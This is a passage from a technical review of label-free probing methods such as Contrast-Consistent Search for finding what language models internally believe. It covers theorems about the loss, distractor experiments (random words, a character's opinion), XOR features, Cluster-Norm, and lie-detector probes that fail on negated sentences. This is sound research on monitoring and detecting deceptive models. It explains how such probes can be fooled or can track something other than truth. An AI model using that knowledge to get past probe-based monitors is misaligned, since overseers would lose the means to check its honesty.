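|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

CCS was four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model, although nearly two thirds of that gain came from T5. Its accuracy also varied about half as much between prompt wordings. CCS closed more than 60% of the gap between guessing, which would score 50%, and a probe trained with labels. It used labels only to choose the sign, and it did not use the model's answers.

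The probes also transferred between tasks. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained separately on each one. This makes it unlikely that CCS was relying on a different quirk in each dataset.

Burns and colleagues then tried to separate what a model outputs from what it represents. They put absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging, but the prefix had little effect on the answers of most other models, and a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect. UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was strange, in which case the test doesn't show that CCS can identify the truth when a model is imitating falsehoods.

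As with Marks and Tegmark's statements, a probe for what people believe could have produced the same scores. The claim that CCS would find the truth where people don't know it therefore depends on the argument that few features satisfy negation-consistency.

### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar and colleagues challenged this argument. Their first theorem shows that for any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, there is a probe that has the lowest possible CCS loss and whose answers match h exactly. The rule could assign 1 to questions whose correct answer is yes, or to questions that contain an even number of letters.

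The proof takes only a few lines. Let the probe output p⁺ = h for the "Yes" version and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" version. The consistency loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.

Because h is either 0 or 1, the confidence loss, min(h, 1 − h)², is zero. Both terms of the loss are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero. The probe's answer to the question is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is ½(h + h) = h.

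Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid function only approaches those values. The second theorem covers probes with any outputs, but it needs a small correction to the loss. In the original version, giving both answers a high probability costs more than giving both a low one: 1.13 against 0.50 in the last two rows of the loss table. There is no good reason for this difference. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a symmetrized confidence loss,

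min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²,

under which both cases cost 0.50.

Any probe can be changed to give any list of answers we choose without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the one we chose, we replace each of its two probabilities with one minus that probability. If p⁺ and p⁻ summed to 1.1 before, they now sum to 0.9, which is just as far from one, so the consistency loss stays the same. The symmetrized confidence loss also stays the same, because the four numbers in it only trade places.

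We can see the consequence by comparing a probe for the truth with a probe for the opinion of Alice, a character who gets two out of four questions wrong.

| Question | Correct answer | Alice's answer | Truth probe, p⁺ / p⁻ | Alice probe, p⁺ / p⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes (1) | Yes (1) | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Is the Sun a planet? | No (0) | Yes (1) | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
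| Is 7 a prime number? | Yes (1) | No (0) | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No (0) | No (0) | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.95 |

On every question, each probe has a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.05², or 0.0025. Both probes therefore have a total loss of 0.01 over the four questions, but the second gets only two answers right. Reversing its sign doesn't help, because it would then get only the other two right. There are 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and a probe with a loss of 0.01 exists for each of them. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most datasets, and the number of ways to answer 600 such questions has 181 digits.

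### What a linear probe can express

As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems show that these probes exist as functions, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them. This limitation matters because a linear probe has to build its output from directions present in the activations.

Suppose the activations contain a feature for Alice's opinion, with the value +1 if she would answer "Yes" and −1 if she would answer "No". The feature has the same value in both versions of a question, so a linear probe that reads only this feature gives both versions the same probability p. The loss on that question is then (2p − 1)² + p², which has a minimum of 0.2 at p = 0.4, far above the 0.0025 per question in the example. To get a low loss, the probe must use a feature that changes sign when the answer changes, such as whether the answer matches Alice's opinion.

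Negation-consistency therefore excludes many features that a linear probe could otherwise use, and Burns and colleagues were right to that extent. The remaining features compare the given answer with something else. One is truth, or whether the answer matches the correct one. Another is whether the answer matches Alice's opinion, which is useful for a model to compute if Alice is about to speak. The prompt, the model and the training procedure determine which of these features a probe finds, and Farquhar and colleagues see no argument that these factors will favor what the model knows. In their experiments, label-free probes sometimes tracked Alice's opinion.

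### How much of the work consistency does

The logic of negation fails to single out truth in theory, and early evidence suggested that it also explains little of CCS's success in practice. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with noticing in the original results that PCA on contrast pairs performs almost as well as CCS, averaging 70.1% against 71.2%, even though PCA has no term for consistency. Emmons concluded that most of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs.

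The two methods have more in common than it seems, however. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the scores that a direction gives to the two halves of a pair. Subtracting the averages makes each score zero on average, so the variance that PCA maximizes is

E[(s⁺ − s⁻)²] = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻],

where E stands for the average over pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA on contrast pairs thus rewards some consistency without anyone asking for it, but it will accept less of it in exchange for a larger spread.

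Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7B with one of the two terms of the CCS loss removed. On five datasets where CCS works well, the full loss gives an average accuracy of about 96%. The consistency loss, which expresses the logic of negation, gives only 65% on its own. The confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues added to prevent a trivial solution, gives 94% on its own, so the probes are almost as accurate on these datasets without the consistency loss.

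A direction along which the activations barely vary gives every statement a probability near 0.5, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to about one whether or not the direction tracks truth. The confidence loss pushes the probe toward directions with a large spread. Contrast pairs often make truth one of these, but if something else has a larger spread, the loss can push the probe away from truth. Schouten and Bloem propose judging consistency relative to the size of the scores, so that s⁺ + s⁻ must be small compared with s⁺ and s⁻ themselves. This turns the search into an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved exactly and gives a ranked list of directions. It makes the search more reliable, but a direction that matches Alice's opinion could still rank as high as truth.

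In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) found that CCS probes are often less consistent than their accuracy suggests. On new questions, their loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that answers 0.4 to everything. An inconsistent probe can still be accurate because its answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.99 and p⁻ is 0.6, the loss is about 0.71, but the average is 0.695, so the probe correctly answers "Yes".

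Roger also tested untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Using the test labels to choose the better sign for each probe explains little of this. With 400 coin flips, about the size of the original test sets, that choice would raise the expected accuracy from 50% to 52%. The rest must come from the activations, where true and false answers to easy questions evidently differ along many directions. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95%, as CCS does in such cases, still removes four fifths of the errors.

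*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail when the dataset does not contain equal numbers of each answer, as all the original experiments did. This may be because CCS subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No". Suppose truth contributes +1 to the activation of a true statement and −1 to that of a false one. If "Yes" is correct for 90% of the questions, the average contribution among "Yes" statements is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Subtracting it leaves 0.2 for a true "Yes" statement and −1.8 for a false one, and the variance due to truth falls from 1 to 0.36. At 99% the variance falls to 0.04, and if every answer is "Yes", the subtraction removes the contribution of truth along with that of the last word. A researcher who balances the dataset to avoid this must already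 know something about the answers. None of the label-free methods tested in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reliably handles imbalanced data or features more prominent than truth.

### Whether more consistency would help

A method could also test for logical constraints on truth beyond negation. For example, two unrelated statements, A and B, can be combined into "A and B" and "A or B". There are 16 ways to mark these four statements as true or false, but only four are logically coherent, because the marks for A and B determine the other two. This test would eliminate most arbitrary rules, such as counting letters.

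It would not eliminate Alice, as long as she reasons correctly from her mistaken views. If she believes A and rejects B, she also rejects "A and B". Of the four coherent markings, one is true and the other three describe people who are wrong about A, B or both. Farquhar and colleagues make a general version of this argument. They expect powerful models to simulate other agents' beliefs, and the features for those beliefs to pass the same consistency tests as a feature for the model's own knowledge. The argument is weaker for people with incoherent beliefs, but a model can presumably simulate many people whose beliefs are coherent.

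A later label-free method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can also predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test designed to defeat it, in which the "better" of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing. Nothing in the prompt described this preference, and the model's judgments of poem quality have little to do with the sun. The predictability requirement thus favors concepts the model already uses. This helps if truth is the most natural one for the task, but it does not rule out another concept that is equally natural to the model.

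### Whether the candidates are few enough to list

Burns had a different answer to the problem of other agents' beliefs. So few features may pass the consistency test that researchers can find them all and then identify the model's own view. Burns expected a model to consistently represent only features that help with most text, such as whether a statement is true and whether people would think so. One celebrity's opinion is of little help unless the prompt mentions that person. Choosing among eight candidates takes three bits of information, and choosing among 1,024 takes ten, far less than labeling thousands of hard questions would require.

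Farquhar and colleagues disagree about the number. They argue that language models can represent very many features, and that knowing what different political groups, cultures, superstitious people and famous individuals believe helps to predict text from the internet. Neither side has counted the features, so both positions are guesses about what models represent.

Roger came closest to counting the directions that CCS could find. Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second with a direction perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly. With UnifiedQA and all datasets combined, the second probe scored 91%, compared with 92% for the first. Roger concluded that at least 20 directions could represent the model's beliefs. Since combinations of them often work too, picking out the right one would take at least 20 bits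 of information.

Burns replied that 20 directions need not mean 20 different sets of answers. If every true statement sat at the point (1, 1, …, 1) in a 20-dimensional space and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), each of the 20 perpendicular axes would separate them perfectly, but all would give identical answers to every question. They would count as one feature for the purpose of finding out what a model believes. This fits another of Roger's results, in which removing the single direction given by the difference in means reduced both CCS and label-trained probes to about chance. In the example, removing the direction (1, 1, …, 1) would move every point to zero, so no probe could tell true statements from false ones.

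I would therefore not treat Roger's experiment as evidence of 20 rival beliefs. A count would be more informative if each new probe had to give different answers from the earlier ones, and if the questions included some on which the plausible candidates disagree. The experiment had few such questions, because Roger kept only datasets on which a label-trained probe was at least 90% accurate.

Even with a short list of candidates, we would still have to choose one. If the list held only the model's own view and a typical human's, Burns suggested using questions that no person can answer. The feature for the human view should then stay near 50%, while the feature for the model's view should be near 0% or 100% if the model knows the answer. This test rules out characters who know less than the model, but not a simulated expert who is equally confident and disagrees with the model on a few points.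 Known facts can decide between the expert's view and the model's only if people can check some of those points.

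## What probes trained without labels find instead of truth

The theorems about the CCS loss leave open whether training would ever find a probe for something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a distractor, a feature unrelated to truth, to questions on which label-free probes usually do well. Because they added the distractor themselves, they could score each probe on both the correct answers and the distractor.

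Their questions came from three datasets that Burns and colleagues had used. IMDb contains positive and negative film reviews, BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about passages, and DBpedia contains short texts to be classified by topic. Their main model was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They also used T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions.

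Alongside CCS, Farquhar and colleagues ran PCA and k-means on the differences between the two activations in each pair. K-means divides points into clusters, here two, by assigning each point to the nearest cluster center. They ran each method 50 times with different random seeds and reported all 50 runs, which shows how much the outcome depends on chance. Burns and colleagues had kept only the CCS probe with the lowest loss out of ten.

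### A random word after the answer

In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review followed by a statement that it is "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of both prompts in a random half of the contrast pairs, and "Shed" to both prompts in the rest.

The label-free methods classified the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations when the prompts had no extra word. Adding the word cut their accuracy on the reviews to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by whether they contained "Banana" or "Shed". The CCS probes differed only in their random starting points, but they divided into groups, and a substantial number of them identified the random word with 100% accuracy.

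The activations still contained information about the reviews' sentiment. In a plot of the top three principal components, the prompts form two large groups by random word, and each group separates more weakly by sentiment.

On the topic questions, truth was more prominent than the random word in Chinchilla's activations. The correct answer lay along the first principal component and the random word along the second, so PCA and k-means still found the correct answer. Some CCS probes found the answer, and others found the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant to the random words, though not with every CCS probe. With T5-11B, all the label-free methods were near chance on the topic questions even without an added distractor, although logistic regression could solve the task. This suggests that a label-free probe can miss truth when truth isn't prominent enough.

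### A character's stated opinion

The second experiment replaced "Banana" with a more natural distractor. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it gives Alice's opinion of whether the review is positive or negative, which is chosen at random. It then asks for the model's own view, and the contrast pair supplies the two possible answers.

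All three label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion but classified the reviews themselves poorly. This time the CCS probes didn't divide into groups. Results were similar on the other datasets, and the Chinchilla result held at every layer Farquhar and colleagues tried. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL required several emphatic repetitions.

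The results fit two explanations equally well. The probes may have found a representation of what Alice believes, or they may detect only whether two words in the prompt are the same, a simpler explanation that Farquhar and colleagues give in a footnote. The prompt uses "positive" or "negative" once for Alice's opinion and once for the answer. Stating her opinion in other words, such as "Alice wants her money back", would help to separate the two explanations.

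According to the prompt, everyone copies Alice, so her answer is the natural one to give. A probe that tracked how well the final word fits the preceding text would therefore also match her opinion. The experiment shows that label-free probes can find a feature that matches Alice's opinion instead of the truth, but it doesn't identify that feature.

### An opinion that the prompt only implies

The third experiment removes the repeated word. Each prompt starts with three worked examples in which Alice chooses between two topics for a text. In the modified version, she gives the wrong answer only when the text is about a company, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". For the final text, the prompt includes no opinion from Alice, only the two possible completions of what she says.

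Half of the final texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues set each probe's sign using only the other half, where Alice is right. A probe for the correct topic should then score near 100% on the company texts, and a probe for Alice's answer should score near 0%.

With Chinchilla, almost half of the 50 CCS probes predicted Alice's answers on company texts, though they did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate on the company texts, but a plot of the activations shows that they too could easily have separated the texts by Alice's answers. With T5-FLAN-XXL, all the methods stayed accurate. The T5-11B probes scored about 60% on other topics and much better on companies with either version of the prompt. They had apparently learned to detect whether a text was about a company.

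In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce the Chinchilla result on three smaller models. With Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate on company texts and none scored near 0%. PCA classified every company text correctly. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the smaller model doesn't represent Alice's aversion prominently enough to distract a probe.

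However, the aversion did affect Mistral's output. When the model completed Alice's sentence, its accuracy on company texts was 96% with the ordinary examples and 39% with the anti-capitalist ones. The probes gave the correct topic while the model's output mostly gave Alice's answer. Label-free probing was designed for this situation, so the result is a success for the approach, but nobody could have predicted it from the Chinchilla result alone, or the Chinchilla result from this one.

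### Why subtraction does not remove the distractor

The "Banana" result is puzzling at first because both members of a contrast pair end in the same word, so the word's contribution should cancel when PCA takes the difference. A linear CCS probe that depended only on the word would have a high loss, so CCS should not be able to use it either.

Whatever survives the subtraction must depend on the appended answer. Write each feature as +1 or −1. Let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let s be +1 if the appended answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". Let y be +1 if the review really is positive and −1 otherwise. The completed prompt is true when the answer matches the review, so its truth value is the product y·s. Now suppose the model also represents the product w·s, which is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed". The activation is then

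x = w·d₁ + s·d₂ + (y·s)·d₃ + (w·s)·d₄,

where the d's are separate directions and the length of each one sets how prominent its feature is.

The usual subtraction of averages removes s·d₂, which depends only on the appended answer. If the reviews and random words are balanced and unrelated, the other terms average to zero and stay as they are. The difference within a pair is therefore

x⁺ − x⁻ = 2y·d₃ + 2w·d₄.

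| Feature | "Banana" pair, before averages are removed | "Shed" pair, before averages are removed | After averages are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, w | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Appended answer, s | 2 | 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Product, w·s | 2 | −2 | 2 and −2 |

The word's own direction is gone, but d₄ now separates "Banana" from "Shed". If d₄ is longer than d₃, PCA will find it. A CCS probe that reads d₄ is also perfectly consistent, because it scores "positive" high and "negative" low for every review with "Banana", and the reverse for every review with "Shed".

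Truth, y·s, is also a product, so it survives the subtraction too. Subtracting a single average for each answer therefore cannot remove one product and keep the other.

Such a product is equivalent to an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. It is not obvious why a model would represent whether exactly one of "Banana" and "positive" is present. Rohin Shah, who worked on the experiment, suggested that models often represent XORs of features. Samuel Marks thought this very unlikely and set out to refute it.

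Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, reports that Shah was right in every case Marks tested. In one test, Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before plain and negated statements about cities and gave them to LLaMA-2-13B. A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the combination has no obvious use. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, a probe did no better than 75%. Detecting whether at least one of the two words is present is enough to reach that accuracy, because it gives the wrong answer for only one of the four combinations, the one with both words. The XOR representation therefore seems to depend on something the model learned.

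Others had less success detecting XORs with probes. One reader tested another model using two features, the name "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes detected each feature with more than 90% accuracy, but their XOR with at most 75%. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, others found XOR accuracy above 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training.

One proposed explanation is interference. If some of the same components compute two features, each feature may look different when the other is present, and a probe can use even a small difference if it is systematic. Another proposed explanation is that early layers compute many combinations because later layers might use any of them. There is not yet enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

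Shah expects most such combinations to be less prominent than the features they combine. This gives a probe trained on ordinary activations some protection from picking up a combination, because the basic features can outweigh it. Contrast pairs remove that protection, because subtraction cancels every feature that doesn't depend on the appended answer. Only truth and other combinations are then left to outweigh an obscure combination.

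This also matters for Burns's plan to list all the candidates for the model's belief. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and combinations of three or more would add many others. In the discussion of his post, Marks thought researchers might cope with features such as "true according to Alice", but not with arbitrary combinations. Shah said he liked both contrast pairs and linear probes but would almost always use them with labels.

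### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues' fourth experiment uses the misconception questions in TruthfulQA, with no added distractor, and compares three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose. The default prompt asks whether an answer is true or false. The "literal" prompt first gives instructions to interpret the question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt says that a Professor Smith was given those same instructions.

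With Chinchilla, label-free probes were much less accurate under the default prompt than under the other two, especially probes using PCA or k-means. The differences between prompts were less systematic in the other models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting what a model knows shouldn't depend on the choice of prompt, and that there is no theoretical reason to prefer one. A researcher could use labels to choose the best prompt, but the method is meant to work without them.

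Laurito and colleagues repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B. They relied mainly on CommonClaim, another set of true and false claims, because they considered their results on TruthfulQA too variable to interpret and many of its questions ambiguous.

| Method | Default prompt | Literal prompt | Professor prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Mistral directly | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
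| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Laurito and colleagues interpret the differences as changes in how good the model's knowledge is, because a prompt can make a model simulate someone better informed. The last row suggests a simpler explanation, that the same information was available under all three prompts but was more prominent under two of them, which made it easier for PCA to find. If the new prompts had improved what the model knew, the label-trained probe should have improved too, and perhaps Mistral's answers as well.

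Farquhar and colleagues' last experiment compares the answers of CCS and PCA. If two methods are each 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the questions. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts. Farquhar and colleagues take this as further evidence that the consistency term in CCS does little. The evidence is fairly weak, because any two competent methods will tend to fail on the same hard questions. But it does suggest that researchers can't use one method as an independent check on the other.

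### Distractors in math problems and political claims

The fullest recent test comes from Canavan and colleagues. Their first dataset consists of school-level math word problems from GSM8K. Each prompt shows a correct and an incorrect solution and claims that the first is more correct than the second. The researchers then added one of three features at random, so that it had no correlation with the correct answer:

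- a remark that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions
- extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops in one solution
- past or future tense in one solution, where the original used the present

The tests on Llama-3.1-8B covered CCS, PCA and methods that ask the model directly. One of these direct methods, bootstrapping, puts the model's earlier answers into the prompt as examples and repeats this several times. It resembles the search for mutually predictable labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* but takes less compute. The tests also included a probe trained on labeled number comparisons, in the hope that it would transfer to the harder problems.

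The professor's remark reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Most stayed within five points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within two with the change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most prominent of the three features to the model. This is plausible, but they infer its prominence from the same drop in accuracy that it is supposed to explain. Measuring how much each feature contributes to the variance of the pair differences would test the explanation directly.

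Unlike "Banana", a professor's opinion is also usually evidence. Llama had to judge the solutions without writing out its reasoning, and if a model can't work out a sum, relying on a professor's opinion is reasonable. A probe that matches the professor's opinion might then correctly detect what the model takes to be true, even though the answer is wrong.

The next two datasets contain naturally occurring competing features. LIAR contains political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness when the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing. This was also true when the question was whether the statement was factually correct, except for ensembles of PCA probes, which combine the scores of many directions.

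In tests on Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. The answers of every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels. Specifying the desired concept in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the probes find it.

The LIAR result is hard to attribute to prominence alone. An 8-billion-parameter model may not contain the facts needed to check a statistic quoted by a politician, so a probe might have little information about correctness to find. Political leaning is easier to judge from the wording. Explicitness doesn't have this problem, since the comment contains everything needed to judge it.

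These scores also favor the label-free methods, because the researchers made two choices that require labels. They chose the better sign for each probe, and they took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on the original math problems.

CCS and PCA did about as well on the math problems, or even better, when trained on only wrong solutions as when trained on a balanced set. This is better than theory predicts, because if every solution is wrong, subtracting the average activation for each answer should remove truth along with the answer. With only correct solutions they did significantly worse, as expected. Wrong solutions may vary more in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave some variation along the truth direction after the average is subtracted.

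### Questions without a right answer

A probe should also give an intermediate score when a statement is neither true nor false, or when the model can't determine whether it is true. Canavan and colleagues tested this on the larger Llama-3.1-70B by mixing the math solutions with normative political claims, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. An ideal probe would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong ones very low scores and the political claims scores in between.

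To measure how close each method came, they calculated how much of the spread in the scores came from the math problems. If G is the set of scores for math and P the set for politics, the relative confidence is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where μ_G and μ_P are the average scores. Suppose the math scores are +1 and −1 in equal numbers. If every political claim scores 0, the relative confidence is 100%. If the political scores are also split between +1 and −1, it is 50%.

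No method without labels for this task reached 60%, although some ranked correct math solutions above wrong ones with an AUROC over 0.8. Even when the two averages are equal, a value below 60% means that the variance of the political scores is more than two thirds that of the math scores. A user who trusted only extreme scores would therefore accept many verdicts on questions with no factual answer.

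The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly learned to separate math from politics, which the formula penalizes through the difference between the averages. This is weak evidence about ordinary use, since few real datasets mix such different material, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge. Bootstrapping ranked the math solutions well but was overconfident about politics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the same research, reports that bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. A label-trained probe did much better after the researchers taught it to give political claims a probability of 0.5, so the activations contain the information needed to distinguish the two kinds of question.

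### Removing distractors by clustering

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called Cluster-Norm, which subtracts the average for each answer separately within the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts. The usual method averages across both groups, which leaves the product w·s from the activation formula in place. Among "Banana" prompts alone, w is always +1, so w·s equals s, and this subtraction removes it. Truth remains because that group contains both positive and negative reviews.

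The researcher need not know about the distractor in advance. The method has four steps:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. Truth and the appended answer have opposite signs in the two halves, so they cancel, while the random word remains.
2. Run a clustering algorithm on these averages. Laurito and colleagues use HDBSCAN, which decides for itself how many clusters there are.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the average "positive" activation from the "positive" activations and rescale them, then do the same for "negative".
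4. Train CCS or run PCA on the result as usual.

On Mistral-7B, this gave the following accuracies for the film reviews.

| Distractor | Method | Usual normalization | Cluster-Norm | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

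The repair worked well against random words, closing more than half of the gap to the label-trained probe. Against Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but hardly changed PCA. Across six models, the benefit was generally smaller for Alice than for random words, and the repair made the results worse with Phi-2. It had almost no effect on the results for the three prompt wordings. Laurito and colleagues say that it doesn't address the problem of distinguishing what a model knows from what a simulated character knows.

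Canavan and colleagues later tried Cluster-Norm on the math problems with the professor's remark and found no appreciable improvement for either CCS or PCA, possibly because the remark doesn't produce neat clusters. "Banana" is the same word every time, but the professor names a different number for each problem. What matters is which of the two solutions that number matches. The averaged activations might cluster by the type of problem instead.

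The method also has trouble when a distractor correlates with truth. Suppose Alice is an expert who is right about 90% of the reviews. In the cluster where she says "positive", about 90% of the reviews are positive, so subtracting the average removes most of the truth feature along with her opinion, as it would in any imbalanced dataset. The experiments avoid this problem by assigning Alice's opinions at random, which isn't possible with real text.

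### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested two other ideas. The first is that truth may be among the hundred or so most prominent features, even if it isn't the first, so a combination of many probes might pick it up. They combined 128 or 256 directions, which were either random or the top principal components. One version builds a consensus by adding the probes one at a time and reversing any probe that disagrees with the current combination on more than half of the examples.

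This stops the probes from canceling each other out, but it does not favor truth. If most of the directions respond to political leaning, their consensus will too. Rescaling the probes so that those with the most variance would not dominate made performance worse on the problems with the professor's remark.

The second idea is to use labels from an easier task, number comparison, to exclude the wrong features. In one version, training minimizes the CCS loss on the hard questions together with an ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons. In another, each of the many probes is weighted according to its AUROC on the number comparisons, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. This weighting should favor truth over the professor's opinion, because no professor appears in the number comparisons.

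Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that avoided picking up political leaning on LIAR, but they failed on Civil Comments. On the mixture of math and politics, a PCA ensemble weighted by easy labels ranked the math solutions worse than some simpler methods did. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the new methods sometimes help but are not reliable on any of the challenges.

Easy labels also bring back the problem of the human simulator, because a probe for what an educated person would say classifies every number comparison correctly and so would receive as much weight as a probe for truth. More varied easy questions might exclude more of the wrong features, but adding other sets of simple statements to the number comparisons made little difference in preliminary tests on the math problems.

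### Why these failures could go unnoticed

In all these experiments, researchers discovered the failure by comparing the probe's outputs with known answers. Label-free probes are most useful when there are no known answers, and most of the checks that are still possible then would not have revealed the failure.

A probe for the word "Banana" can have as low a CCS loss as a probe for truth, so a low loss doesn't show that a probe has found truth. Testing on new questions from the same source won't reveal the problem if they contain the same distractor. Comparing the probe with one from a second method may not reveal it either, since PCA, k-means and CCS all produced probes that predicted Alice's opinion when the prompt stated it.

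Training from many random starting points is more promising. In the "Banana" and anti-capitalist experiments, some CCS probes gave very different answers from others. This disagreement could be seen without labels, and it would have been a warning that at least two features were competing. Keeping only the probe with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, hides that warning. In the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, nearly all the CCS probes learned the same wrong feature, so the warning would not have appeared.

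A researcher could also check the probe on questions that people can answer, but Canavan and colleagues warn that good results on standard benchmarks may create false confidence, because real uses can have distractors that the benchmarks lack. Their example is detecting an AI that breaks the law in ways that humans would not notice. Nobody could assemble a representative set of such cases with correct labels, so the probe might appear to work until it missed a serious one.

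Farquhar and colleagues' design offers one test that needs no correct answers. A researcher can insert a distractor at random into the real questions and check whether the probe's answers follow it. If they do, the probe is not safe to use. If they don't, the researcher has ruled out only that distractor, and the questions may contain others that nobody has thought to test.

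## The case that probes trained with labels learn correlates of truth

A probe trained with labels is unlikely to rely on a random word such as "Banana", but it can still learn features that usually accompany truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave the first clear example in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt a well-known probe that worked across topics and tested it on sentences containing "not", where it mostly did worse than guessing.

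### Probes that failed on negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell introduced the probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they built the statements from tables and made each false one by taking a value from the wrong row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

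The probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it can use patterns that a linear probe can't. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. They reasoned that success on an unfamiliar topic must mean the probe was extracting the model's "internal belief". At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, and 83% for Llama-2-7B. Asking OPT directly about the statements after showing it a few labeled examples gave only 54%. The same kind of network trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, also reached only 54%, so the labels aren't easy to predict from the statements' wording.

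Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters and added 10,000 statements about capitals. Their version also did well on held-out topics. They then negated some of the statements about facts and companies, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test statements | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
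|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, plain | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Facts, negated | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Facts, negated, after training on other negated statements | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies, plain | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Companies, negated | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Companies, negated, after training on other negated statements | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

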